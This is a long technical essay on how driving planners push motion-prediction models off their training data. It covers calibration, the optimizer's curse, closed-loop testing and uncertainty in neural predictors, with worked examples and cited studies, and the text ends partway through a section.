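# How a planner pushes its prediction model off its training data, and why the resulting forecasts can be overconfident

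## What does it mean for a planner to leave its predictor's training data?

Motion prediction is the task of forecasting where nearby people and vehicles will be over the next few seconds. Self-driving cars and robots that move among people need these forecasts to choose a path through space that others are about to use. Most current systems learn to forecast from recordings of real traffic, and a separate component, the planner, uses the forecasts to decide what the car should do. The forecasts may be good for the kind of driving in the recordings, but the planner may choose a different kind, on which the recordings give little guidance. The model still returns a forecast, often with high confidence. If it wrongly predicts that another driver will give way, the car may pull out in front of them.

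Engineers call the car or robot under control the *ego vehicle*. Its *planner* chooses its path by comparing the estimated costs of several candidates, and its *predictor* is the learned model that forecasts the paths of other road users. The predictor's *training distribution* is the range and frequency of situations and behaviours in the data it learned from. Situations and behaviours that are rare or absent in that data are *off-distribution*. Most of the evidence on this subject comes from driving. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025), a survey, attributes this to large public benchmarks, which robotics mostly lacks because homes and factories differ from one another far more than roads do.

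### The predict-then-plan cycle

Many driving systems forecast first and plan second, an arrangement that Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) describe in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*. The vehicle's sensors and tracking software produce a list of nearby road users with their recent positions, speeds and headings, and a map adds lanes and crossings. The predictor uses this to forecast how those road users will move. The planner generates candidate paths for the vehicle. In the planner that the paper proposes, the basic set contains fifteen paths, which combine five target speeds, from 20 to 100 percent of the speed limit, with three sideways offsets a metre apart.

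A cost function then scores every candidate against the forecasts. The one in *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is fairly typical. It penalises a candidate that collides with another road user's forecast path or comes too close to it, scales the penalty by that path's weight, and rewards progress and comfort. The vehicle carries out the first fraction of a second of the best-scoring candidate, then repeats the cycle with new observations. In the simulations in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023), each execution step lasts 0.03 seconds.

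Many forecast errors do little harm when the planner replans constantly, because a better forecast soon replaces the wrong one. Errors matter more once the vehicle has committed to a maneuver. A car whose front is already across the line has fewer candidate plans left, and some of those are bad.

### What a predictor takes in, puts out and learns from

A large predictor built mostly by researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, shows the usual form. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, give their model two seconds of history for the vehicles in a scene, together with the lane markings, and it forecasts the next 15 seconds. The output for each vehicle is a set of possible paths, 287 of them in this case. Each path has a probability, and each point along it has a spread, which says how far from that point the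 vehicle might be. Written out, the probability density of a whole future path s₁, …, s_T is

p(s₁, …, s_T) = Σₖ πₖ · Πₜ N(sₜ; μₖₜ, Cₖₜ)

where πₖ is the probability of path k, μₖₜ is the position that path k reaches at time t, and N is a bell curve around that position whose width the matrix Cₖₜ sets. For a car at a junction, one path might turn left with probability 0.3 and another go straight with probability 0.6, with the remainder spread over less likely paths.

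The model is trained on recorded scenes with known outcomes. For each vehicle, training selects the forecast path whose endpoint is nearest to where the vehicle went, then adjusts the model to give that path more probability and fit its points more closely to the true ones. Tolstaya and colleagues did this with 19 million scenes, or 18 years of continuous driving. The training objective still measures only how well forecasts match futures that happened, with no term for what the other driver would have done if the ego vehicle had behaved differently.

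In the recordings, the ego vehicle mostly drives like a competent human. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) present nuPlan, a widely used driving dataset and simulator, in *Towards learning-based planning*. They collected its 1,282 hours of driving with people at the wheel, whom they instructed to drive naturally and safely. They add that most other datasets mix manual and automated driving. The ego vehicle in those datasets is therefore not always driven by a human, but an automated test car with a safety operator on board is also unlikely to make bold manoeuvres.

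### An assertive entry to a roundabout

Suppose the ego vehicle is stopped at the entry to a roundabout, and another car, already circulating, has right of way. That car is 24 metres from the point where the two paths would cross and is travelling at 8 metres per second, so it will get there in three seconds. In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) describe much the same scene, in which a robot car plans to enter aggressively and make the human driver yield.

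Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 10 points to waiting for the next gap, 0 to entering when the other driver yields, and 100 to entering when the driver does not. If the predictor gives a 95 percent chance of yielding, entering has an expected penalty of 5, so the planner enters. If the real chance is 60 percent, the expected penalty is 40, and the planner should have waited. Entering is the better choice only when the chance of yielding is above 90 percent, so a fairly small error in the forecast can change the decision.

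We can reasonably assume that most drivers at that line would wait, and that those who enter mostly do so because the gap is long, or because the circulating car has begun to slow or is plainly about to leave by an earlier exit. The recordings therefore contain many entries that end well, but very few in which a car enters three seconds ahead of a driver who has shown no sign of slowing. Those few cases are weak evidence for estimating the number that the planner's decision depends on.

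Exactly where the planner leaves the data depends on the design of the predictor. An *ego-conditioned* predictor takes the ego vehicle's planned path as an input and forecasts the others' paths given that plan. With such a model the off-distribution input appears during scoring, before the car has moved at all, because one of the candidates is an entry that the recordings hardly contain. (Whether the model should treat the plan as something it has observed or as something imposed from outside is a further problem, and the main concern of Tang and colleagues.)

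A predictor without that input produces a single forecast, which the planner applies to all fifteen candidates. Tolstaya and colleagues observe that such a model must either account implicitly for everything the ego vehicle might do or ignore interaction. In effect, it assumes that the car at the line will do what cars at that line usually did. An assertive candidate breaks this assumption while the input is still ordinary. A second later, the car is halfway into the lane and its recent history is unusual, so the input is off-distribution as well.

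Wang and colleagues call a change in the inputs *covariate shift* and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes *concept shift*. An assertive planner can cause either one, even though the other driver's habits have not changed. Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) test a remedy in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*. They also say in passing that behaving very differently from the recorded experts pushes the predictor off its data and makes its forecasts worse.

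None of this establishes the direction of the error. The predictor could just as well forecast that the circulating car will keep going when its driver would have braked, in which case the ego vehicle only waits unnecessarily. Separate arguments are needed to show that the errors tend to favour the planner.

### Shift from the world and shift from the planner

Most research on unfamiliar situations concerns changes in the world, such as a new city, snow, or a kind of vehicle missing from the training data. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses a dataset whose test portion adds Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, along with rain, sleet and snow. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (2021) tests predictors on a roundabout exit for which they had no training data.

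Such shifts measurably worsen forecasts. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) divided about 45,000 recorded scenes so that the test set differed from the training set in a chosen respect. In one version, the test set contained the scenes with the most vehicles irrelevant to the ego vehicle's behaviour, with those vehicles deleted. Ideally, deleting them should not affect the forecasts, but the error in the forecast end position rose by 21 to 27 percent for the four modern predictors tested. With a random split, it changed by little more than 1 percent in either direction. These shifts came from re-sorting and editing recordings, though, not from a planner.

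*Planner-induced shift* is the change that the planner's own choices cause in the situations where the predictor is used. It can occur on a dry day, on the same street where the engineers collected their data. Recording more ordinary driving does little to reduce it, because another million hours of patient drivers at roundabouts adds few forced entries. The shift also changes whenever someone retunes the planner. If the penalty for waiting rises from 10 points to 30, the car will enter at any forecast of yielding above 70 percent, so it will attempt entries it would have declined before, even though the predictor and the city have not changed.

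*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, comes closer. It tests planners in two separate ways. The first moves them to 1,182 scenes from four German cities and San Francisco, many full of pedestrians and cyclists. The second adds random noise to the ego vehicle's steering and acceleration, so that it strays from its planned path into positions where a careful driver would not be. The important difference is that noise pushes the car left as readily as right, whereas a planner chooses its departures from the data by their score.

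### Two meanings of "overconfident"

The literature uses "overconfident" for two faults. One is an *overconfident forecast*, which gives an outcome a higher probability than the rate at which it occurs. A predictor is *calibrated* if events it gives a 95 percent probability happen about 95 times in 100. Suppose that on 100 occasions it gave a 95 percent probability that the other driver would yield, and the driver yielded on only 60 of them. The forecasts implied 5 failures, but there were 40. The spread of predicted positions can also be overconfident, if vehicles often end up outside the region where the model placed nearly all the probability.

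Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together. One driver who fails to yield after a 95 percent forecast doesn't show that the predictor is miscalibrated, since five in a hundred such forecasts should fail. Measured calibration also depends on which forecasts are counted. Suppose the predictor issued 10,000 forecasts of "yields, 95 percent". Of these, 9,900 concerned ordinary merges, and 9,440 of those came true. The other 100 concerned forced entries, and only 60 of those came true. The total is 9,500 out of 10,000, which is perfect calibration. An engineer who checked only the total would miss that the predictor is badly overconfident in the situations where the assertive planner uses it.

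The other fault is an *overconfident plan*, which leaves too little margin because it relies on a wrong forecast, whatever probability the forecast gave. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues use the word this way in *Driving is a Game* when they warn of "overconfident behavior" in planners that assume everyone else will comply. The forecast behind such a plan may give only a modest probability. One of the two planners that Tran and colleagues tested treats the forecast paths as certain. If a planner of this kind uses only the most likely path, and its predictor gives another car a 60 percent chance of yielding, it will drive into the gap as though the car were certain to yield, even though cars given that forecast yield only 60 times in 100.

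A predictor can also be overconfident without doing any damage. If waiting has almost no downside, the car waits even on a 95 percent forecast. So better calibration will not fix a planner that discards the probabilities, and a drop in collisions does not show that the forecasts improved.

### Log replay, reactive simulation and the closed loop

How much a test can reveal about a planner leaving its predictor's training data depends on which road users can react to which others. In an *open-loop* test, the ego vehicle follows its recorded path, and researchers compare the system's outputs with the recording. In a *closed-loop* test, the vehicle carries out the planner's choices, which change what it observes next.

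An open-loop test cannot evaluate forecasts for the forced entry. Tang and colleagues point out that a fixed dataset lets researchers check forecasts only for the path the ego vehicle took, not for an arbitrary plan. Different predictors lead to different driving, which draws different responses from the traffic, but a recording holds only one set of responses. Tran and colleagues call the resulting mismatch the "dynamics gap". Across eight predictors, they found no strong correlation between accuracy on fixed data and driving performance in a simulator, but accuracy measured during the simulated driving did correlate strongly with performance.

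A closed-loop test for the ego vehicle still has to determine how other road users behave. Under *log replay*, they repeat their recorded paths and cannot react. In the roundabout, if the recorded ego driver waited, the circulating car will continue at 8 metres per second even when the ego vehicle is in its way, and the forced entry ends in a crash that a real driver might have prevented. *SimNet* (2021) reports a milder form of this problem. When the ego vehicle drove slightly slower than in the recording, the car behind ran into it, and the test logged a rear-end collision that is not evidence of how well the planner drives.

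Log replay can also make a planner look better than it is. Canevaro and colleagues note that a vehicle which leaves its recorded path may enter areas that the original car's sensors could not see. People who were in those areas are missing from the simulation, so the vehicle appears to drive safely through space that was actually occupied.

In *reactive simulation* the simulated road users respond to what the ego vehicle does, so the quality of the result depends on the quality of their responses. The reactive cars in nuPlan follow the centre of their lane and set their speed by a simple car-following rule. They brake for a vehicle that cuts in and are never distracted or angry, so pulling out in front of one may work in simulation when it would have gone badly with a real driver. nuPlan still replays the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists because, as Karnchanachari and colleagues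 explain, their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

An alternative is to simulate other road users with learned models, but this has problems too. *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation* (2022) found that simulated cars behave in undesirable ways when a predictor controls them directly. In *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), an attempt to make surrounding cars reactive produced cars that closely copied their recorded paths, so the result was nearly the same as log replay. Even a learned simulator that does react was trained on recordings of ordinary driving, so a forced entry is off-distribution for it too. If it shares the predictor's mistake about who yields, the test will make the wrong forecast look correct. Testing in real traffic avoids this problem, but Tang and colleagues note that comparing forecasts with what people actually do is expensive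 and dangerous.

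## Why does planning seek out the forecasts that are wrong?

A predictor that learned from very few forced entries will misjudge them, and its forecasts could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. These errors don't cancel out over many decisions, because the planner carries out only the plans that look good. It rejects a plan when the forecast is wrongly pessimistic, so nobody learns that the plan would have worked, but the car drives the plan when the forecast is wrongly optimistic.

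This selection of favourable errors is one of three ways a planner comes to depend on forecasts that its data can't support. The other two, unusual inputs and reactions that nobody recorded, make forecasts less accurate without biasing them in any particular direction. Selection then biases the forecasts the planner uses towards optimism.

### Unusual inputs and unrecorded reactions

An input is unusual when the ego vehicle's recent motion, or the candidate plan given to an ego-conditioned predictor, resembles little in the training data. A learned model may then repeat what it learned. In *PlanT 2.0* (2025), researchers placed a car at various distances from a construction obstacle and looked at the path that a learned planner produced. At moderate distances, the path went round the obstacle. When the car started unusually close, the planner failed to steepen the lane change, and the path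 ran into the obstacle. The expert driver behind the training data had always changed lanes in much the same way, so the model had mostly memorised one manoeuvre. This is indirect evidence about predictors, because the planner chooses a path for the ego vehicle and doesn't forecast the paths of other road users. But a predictor with equally uniform training data could plausibly fail in the same way, by forecasting the usual response to an unusual move.

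The training data can lack examples of how drivers react even when the input looks ordinary. A driver who finds a car pulling out three seconds ahead might brake, swerve, or speed up to close the gap. The recordings contain too few cases of cars forcing their way in to show how often people do each, and giving the predictor the ego vehicle's plan as an extra input doesn't supply that information. *Forecasting the Past* lists both behavioural and environmental shifts as causes of incorrect forecasts, but this supports the point only in general terms.

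### How replanning carries the vehicle further out

Suppose that at the roundabout, a plan that creeps forward half a metre scores slightly better than waiting, because the predictor forecasts that the circulating car will ease off. The ego vehicle creeps forward, and a moment later the planner plans again from a position that few recorded drivers were in with another car so close. The predictor's forecasts now contain larger errors. Some of those errors make moving further forward score better than it should, and the planner picks it. After a few cycles the car is well into the lane. The planner might never have chosen to go that far in a single plan from the line, but it got there in small steps, each starting from a less familiar position than the last.

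Forecasts can degrade in a similar way within a single plan if the model predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as input to the next. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) studies planners that repeatedly adjust a sequence of actions in whatever direction improves the predicted outcome. Nothing keeps those actions close to the training data, so they can take the model into states that were rare or absent in training. Small errors then accumulate over the rest of the plan.

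Replanning also corrects mistakes, at least until the vehicle is committed to a maneuver. According to *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), planners that use learned models usually look only a few steps ahead, partly because errors build up, and rely on new observations to correct the plan. Some planners also tolerate drifting into unusual positions. Canevaro and colleagues found that CaRL, which learned to drive by trial and error (reinforcement learning), lost at most 8 percent of its performance even under their strongest random drift.

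### A small training error can hide a large one

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a general version of this problem. In the procedure they call "Batch", an engineer collects data once, fits a model to it, and computes the best policy according to that model. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. Recording traffic, training a predictor and then planning with it follows the same pattern. Their Theorem 3.1 limits how badly the resulting policy can do:

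J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + ½ · [c(π̂) + c(π′)] · H · ε_prd

The terms are as follows.

- J(π̂) is the expected total cost, in the real world, of π̂, the policy computed from the learned model. A cost one step later counts for less by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1.
- J(π′) is the same quantity for any other policy π′ that we want to compare with, such as that of a careful human driver.
- ε_oc is the amount by which π′ beats π̂ according to the learned model. If the optimiser has done its job, this is close to zero or negative.
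- ε_prd is the model's average prediction error over the training distribution. For each state and action, the error is the L1 distance between the true and predicted probabilities of the next state, which means the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 when the two distributions don't overlap at all.
- H equals γC/(1 − γ)², where C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost of a single step. It converts prediction error into total cost, and it grows quickly as the future counts for more.
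- c(π) compares the policy with the data. For every state and action, divide how often the policy π visits it by how often the training data do. The coefficient c(π) is the largest of these ratios.

The coefficient c(π̂) in the bound equals 1 if the new policy's behavior matches the data exactly, and it can't be lower. It is at least 50 if the policy does something fifty times as often as it occurs in the data, and infinite if the policy does something that never occurs in the data.

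Suppose that forced entries and their immediate aftermath make up 0.0005 of the training data, or one moment in 2,000. The model is completely wrong in this region, with an L1 error of 2, and perfect everywhere else. Its average training error is 0.0005 × 2 = 0.001, which most engineers would accept. If the policy computed from this model spends 20 percent of its time in the region, the model's average error under that policy is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. This is 400 times as large, although the model hasn't changed. The coefficient c(π̂) is at least 0.2 / 0.0005, which is also 400.

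If each step costs between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, then H is 90 and the worst possible total cost is 10. If both policies behaved like the data, the last term of the bound would be 90 × 0.001 = 0.09, so prediction error could add very little to the total cost. But if c(π̂) is 400 and c(π′) is 1, the last term is about 18. That exceeds the worst possible total cost, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

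A policy can still be good even if its guarantee is empty. Ross and Bagnell show that the bound is tight, meaning that in some cases the policy really is as bad as the formula allows. But L1 distance measures only the size of the model's error, not whether the model is too optimistic or too pessimistic. The model could overestimate the danger in that region, and then the planner would stay away.

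According to a remark after the theorem, the model may badly underestimate costs in a region that the data rarely cover, which encourages the policy to go there. This makes the 20 percent in the example less arbitrary than it looks. A policy could easily spend that much of its time in a region where the model underestimates costs, but will hardly ever do so where the model overestimates them. This is an informal argument that the worst case is likely in practice, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

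More data of the same kind helps less than we might expect. Ross and Bagnell split the training error into a part that comes from having a limited sample, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, and a part that remains because no model of the chosen type fits reality exactly. The same coefficients multiply whatever remains. For an engineer who can collect data only once, they conclude that the best choice is often to sample all states and actions equally. On public roads that would mean pulling out in front of people about as often as waiting for them. (Their own solution is to keep collecting data under each new policy.)

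The theorem models the world one step at a time, while most traffic predictors forecast several seconds at once, so I wouldn't read much into the exact size of H for a car. The ratio of how often the planner takes an action to how often that action appears in the data matters for both kinds of prediction.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest forecast can produce optimism even if the predictor is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for decision analysis, in which people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, we should expect the chosen option to turn out worse than its estimate.

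*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that works equally well for costs. Let A be the plan the planner chooses, which has the lowest estimated cost, and let B be the plan with the lowest true cost. Then A's estimated cost is no higher than B's, and its true cost is no lower. So A's estimated cost minus its true cost is no greater than the same difference for B. Since the estimates are unbiased, the difference for B averages zero, and the difference for A must average zero or less. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow a bell curve.

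The size of the effect depends on the number of options and the noise in the estimates. If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent bell-curve errors, Smith and Winkler calculate that the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, the figure is 1.54.

Now suppose a planner has ten familiar plans and ten unfamiliar ones. Each familiar plan has a true cost of 10, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 1. Each unfamiliar plan has a true cost of 12, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 4 because there is little data about it. All the estimates are right on average. The lowest estimate will be about 10 − 1.54 × 1, or 8.5, among the familiar plans and about 12 − 1.54 × 4, or 5.8, among the unfamiliar ones.

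The planner will therefore pick an unfamiliar plan about 87% of the time. Its predicted score is roughly 6, where lower is better, but its actual score is 12, and the planner could have chosen a plan that scores 10. The predictor in this example doesn't favour unfamiliar plans on average. They are picked so often because their estimates vary more and the planner picks the lowest estimate.

Searching over many plans makes this much worse. With one plan of each kind, the unfamiliar one would look better only about 31% of the time. With a hundred of each, the lowest predicted cost would be about 7.5 among the familiar plans and about 2 among the unfamiliar ones.

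In the forced entry example, entering is worthwhile only if the other driver yields more than 90 percent of the time, and the real figure was 60 percent. If the planner considers ten versions of the entry, with slightly different speeds and positions, and the predictor's estimates scatter around 60 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the highest estimate will be about 90 percent, right at the threshold for entering.

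That calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that the ten errors are independent. Ten versions of one manoeuvre would probably share most of their error, and shared errors have less effect on the choice. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the decision maker will pick an overestimated option. If the errors are always the same, that chance falls to 50 percent, and the chosen option's estimate is right on average.

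Prediction errors can change the planner's choice only if they affect some plans more than others. If the predictor places the circulating car too far back, the error doesn't favor one entry over another, but it makes every entry look better relative to waiting. An ego-conditioned predictor makes a separate forecast for each candidate plan, which presumably allows the errors to differ more between plans.

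The effect also shrinks if the plans' true values are far apart, because the planner then usually picks the plan that is truly best. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in the original paper's simulation and shows that the effect shrinks more slowly than first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05.

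### Measurements of planners exploiting learned models

Reinforcement learning researchers have known about this problem since at least 2018, when Arumugam, Abel and colleagues called it "planner overfitting" in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by analogy with a model that fits the noise in its training data. The best recent measurements come from *world models*, which forecast the results of a robot's own actions, usually from camera images. The model compresses each image into a list of numbers and forecasts how that list will change. The planner searches for actions whose predicted final state is closest to an image of the goal, and the remaining distance is called the predicted cost.

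In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether a longer search finds better plans. Their main planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples 300 more around those, and repeats this for 30 iterations. After every iteration, they ran the current plan in a simulator. In a task called Wall, where an agent has to get through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 iterations, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling.

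The declines were much smaller on the other two tasks, from 68 to 64 percent for a robot arm moving a cube and from 80 to 77 percent for another pair of rooms. Tian and colleagues then tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and counted the problems that a planner solved at some iteration but failed with its final plan. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 percent of the problems the planner had solved earlier. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent, including two combinations where it failed on none.

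They also measured how the search comes to choose candidates by their prediction errors. They carried out 50 candidates from a single iteration on Wall and compared the predicted costs with the true ones. At iteration 10, about 85 percent of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates reflected a difference in true cost. At iteration 20, only 44 percent did. By then, most of the good candidates probably had similar true costs, so the planner was choosing between them mainly on the basis of prediction error.

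Tian and colleagues, however, traced the Wall result to an error in the public training data, where the recorded positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it did in the images. The model learned to underestimate how far an action would move the agent, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. When they retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82 percent and the share of lost problems fell from 52 to 5 percent. This most dramatic example therefore shows a search finding a systematic error that ordinary validation had missed, and it isn't clear evidence about the effects of sparse data.

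The cube task is less dramatic but more relevant to driving. The planner failed on 16 percent of the problems it had previously solved, although only 3 percent of its actions were outside the range of the training data. Forcing all actions back into that range did not change that failure rate, because the failures came from unusual combinations of ordinary actions. A forced entry similarly combines normal acceleration and steering with unusual timing.

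*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the role of the search. In its experiment, a planner adjusts the actions of a simulated robot in a maze step by step to lower the predicted cost. The paper defines *optimism* as the true error (how far from its target the robot ended up) minus the predicted error. An adjustment can therefore lower the predicted error either by improving the plan or by increasing the optimism. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 steps, but it was 23.4 after 90 steps. By then, optimism had risen from 8.6 at the start to 16.7.

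The researchers then kept the model fixed and changed where the plans came from. At each of 300 saved moments, the model scored eight plans from each of three sources, and they carried out every plan from that moment.

| Source of the eight plans | Mean optimism | How often the model picked the best plan | True error of the plan it picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by the planner | 17.4 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
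| Recorded actions from similar positions | 1.9 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Proposals from a network trained on recordings | 1.2 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

Picking at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5 percent of the time, so the model was useless for choosing between plans that the search had already optimised against it. The same model's forecasts could separate good plans from bad ones when the plans resembled the recordings. This is good evidence that optimism depends on how a planner generates its candidates, as well as on the model's accuracy.

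Familiarity wasn't enough to make a plan good. The recorded actions had little optimism but gave the worst results, because they came from robots in similar positions that were mostly heading elsewhere. The trained network took the goal into account and did best. Its true error was only slightly lower than the search's, at 23.0 against 24.3, but the search had more than ten times as much optimism. In this maze, exploitation greatly distorted the planner's forecasts but only slightly worsened the robot's results. I expect the same distortion would affect a car's driving more, because its planner uses the forecasts to decide how much room to leave.

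*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. In 16 test cases, the planner succeeded 9 times when allowed 4 adjustments at one planning decision, 8 times when allowed 8, and 7 times when allowed 12. Both additional failures came from the same scene, so this is weak evidence for a general effect. In that scene, the extra adjustments produced plans that scored better under the model but failed.

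### When the effect is small

Some experiments have found little exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a navigation task to test whether those that follow the model's gradients exploit it more than those that sample at random. For 10-step plans, all of them overestimated their returns by similar amounts, between 2.05 and 2.19 points. Some overestimation was expected because the researchers had trained the model's estimate of long-term value to lean high. For 30-step plans, the overestimate grew to between 2.41 and 2.56 points, so plan length mattered more than the choice of planner.

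*Dream-MPC* (2026) found that predicted and actual returns were close on a task where a two-jointed pendulum has to swing upright. It attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. The result covers only one task, and the model was fairly accurate.

Replanning also helped in Tian and colleagues' experiments. When the planner could observe the result of its first plan and try again, success rose from 64 to 70 percent on the cube task and from 77 to 85 percent in the second pair of rooms. In these tasks, a failed plan mostly wastes time. The tasks also involve no other people, so the results don't show how often a planner would exploit a wrong forecast of someone's reaction.

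Most driving planners search far less widely than these robots do. A planner that chooses among fifteen paths, most of them close to what a human would drive, has fewer chances to find a large favourable error. If the earlier example had fourteen familiar plans and one unfamiliar one, the planner would pick the unfamiliar plan about 18 times in 100, compared with 87 when there were ten of each.

Limiting the planner to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee that the model will rank them correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. For finite sets, an earlier result guarantees that a reward function can be usefully simplified without reversing the order of any two policies. The paper gives a counterexample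 showing that this guarantee doesn't extend to models in general. One reversed pair may not matter much in practice, because the definition doesn't account for how large the mistake is or whether the planner would ever face that choice.

A short list of proposals can also leave out the plan the car needs. Distelzweig and colleagues show a scene in which the ego vehicle has to make several lane changes to reach its goal. They generated fifteen proposals with each of several learned planners, and none included a lane change. They also gave existing planners perfect forecasts of everyone else's movements and found that the planners drove no better. Selecting favourable forecast errors can't have been the main problem for those planners, because removing the errors didn't help. The paper concludes that they made poor use of forecasts, which protects them from this failure.

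Replanning also increases the number of paths a planner compares: fifteen paths compared ten times a second make 150 each second. If the planner had an 18 percent chance of choosing an unfamiliar plan in each cycle, and the errors were independent from one cycle to the next, it would have about an 86 percent chance of choosing one at least once in ten cycles. Real errors persist between cycles, so the true probability should be well below that, but one such choice is enough to make a car pull out.

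## Why does a neural network stay confident where it has no data?

When a planner picks a plan because the forecast errs in its favour, the harm is greatest if the forecast is also confident. In the roundabout example, the planner pulls out only if the predictor puts the chance of yielding above 90 percent. If the predictor's probabilities fell towards 50 percent on unfamiliar manoeuvres, the car would stay at the line. Standard training doesn't make them fall, but they may fall anyway, depending on how the network extrapolates. Research on this extrapolation supports both outcomes.

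### Two kinds of uncertainty

The circulating driver may brake or carry on, and even a perfect model of drivers could not always predict which, because nothing visible in the scene determines the choice. Researchers call this *aleatoric* uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on forecasting human body motion, associates epistemic uncertainty with extrapolating beyond the training data.

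The two add up. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) splits the uncertainty about a vehicle's motion at time t into two parts,

Σ_total,t = Σ_ale,t + Σ_epi,t

where each Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how widely the predicted values may vary and in which directions.

The same sum works for a single yes-or-no event. Suppose two models fit the recordings equally well, but for a forced entry one gives a 95 percent chance of yielding and the other 25 percent. Their average is 60 percent. An event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variances that the two models imply separately are 0.0475 and 0.1875, which average 0.1175. The remaining 0.1225 is the variance between their forecasts. About half of the uncertainty is therefore disagreement between models, and neither model's output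 contains it. An engineer who trained only the first model would see 95 percent, and the car would pull out. (Training several models and comparing them is a common way to estimate the missing half.)

### Why likelihood training covers only one of them

Predictors that output probabilities mostly learn by maximum likelihood, which means that training adjusts the network to give more probability to what happened in each recording. Suppose n recorded scenes look the same to the network, and the other driver yielded in k of them. If the network gives yielding a probability p in all of these scenes, they contribute

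−k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p)

to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. This is smallest when p = k/n. A network that fits the data well will output 95 percent if drivers yielded in 19 scenes out of 20, and also if they yielded in 19,000 out of 20,000. The output is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the number of scenes behind it appears nowhere.

If n is zero, both terms vanish, so the loss is the same whatever the network outputs for that input. The output is then a by-product of fitting the network to other scenes, and it could be 95 percent, 50 percent or 3 percent.

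Some predictors don't output even aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* starts from one such predictor, X-TRACK, which outputs a single path for each vehicle with no measure of confidence.

### Path probabilities and the spread around each path

A predictor gives each possible path a probability and a spread, and either can be wrong when the other is right. For example, it might correctly give a car a 60 percent chance of slowing down but predict too narrow a range of positions for the car if it does.

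*Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) calls the usual training rule *winner-takes-all* because it adjusts the positions and spread of only the predicted path closest to the recorded one. In DONUT, the predictor the paper starts from, a second part of the loss adjusts the path probabilities.

The usual benchmarks do little to test whether a predictor's confidence is justified. One common score is the distance between the vehicle's recorded end point and the nearest of six predicted end points. This score doesn't depend on the probabilities assigned to the paths, so a predictor that gave the correct path a probability of 1 percent scores as well as one that gave it 90 percent. The main score on Waymo's benchmark uses the probabilities only to rank paths and doesn't require them to add up to 1.

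Knoche and colleagues tested calibration indirectly. They drew samples from a predictor's full distribution and chose the six end points that would give the smallest error if that distribution were right. For DONUT trained by winner-takes-all, this raised the actual error from 1.05 to 1.08 metres. When they instead trained the network on the likelihood of the whole distribution, the procedure lowered the error from 1.22 to 1.02 metres. For one version of QCNet, an established predictor, the error more than doubled, from 1.34 to 2.96 metres. They attribute this to QCNet aligning the spread of its predictions with the vehicle's last observed heading, which is the wrong direction on bends. The test scenes came from the same dataset as the training scenes, so these faults occur even without a shift away from the training data.

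Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, measured the spread directly for pedestrians. In one dimension, the usual loss for a prediction with error e and spread σ is, up to a constant,

log σ + e² / (2σ²)

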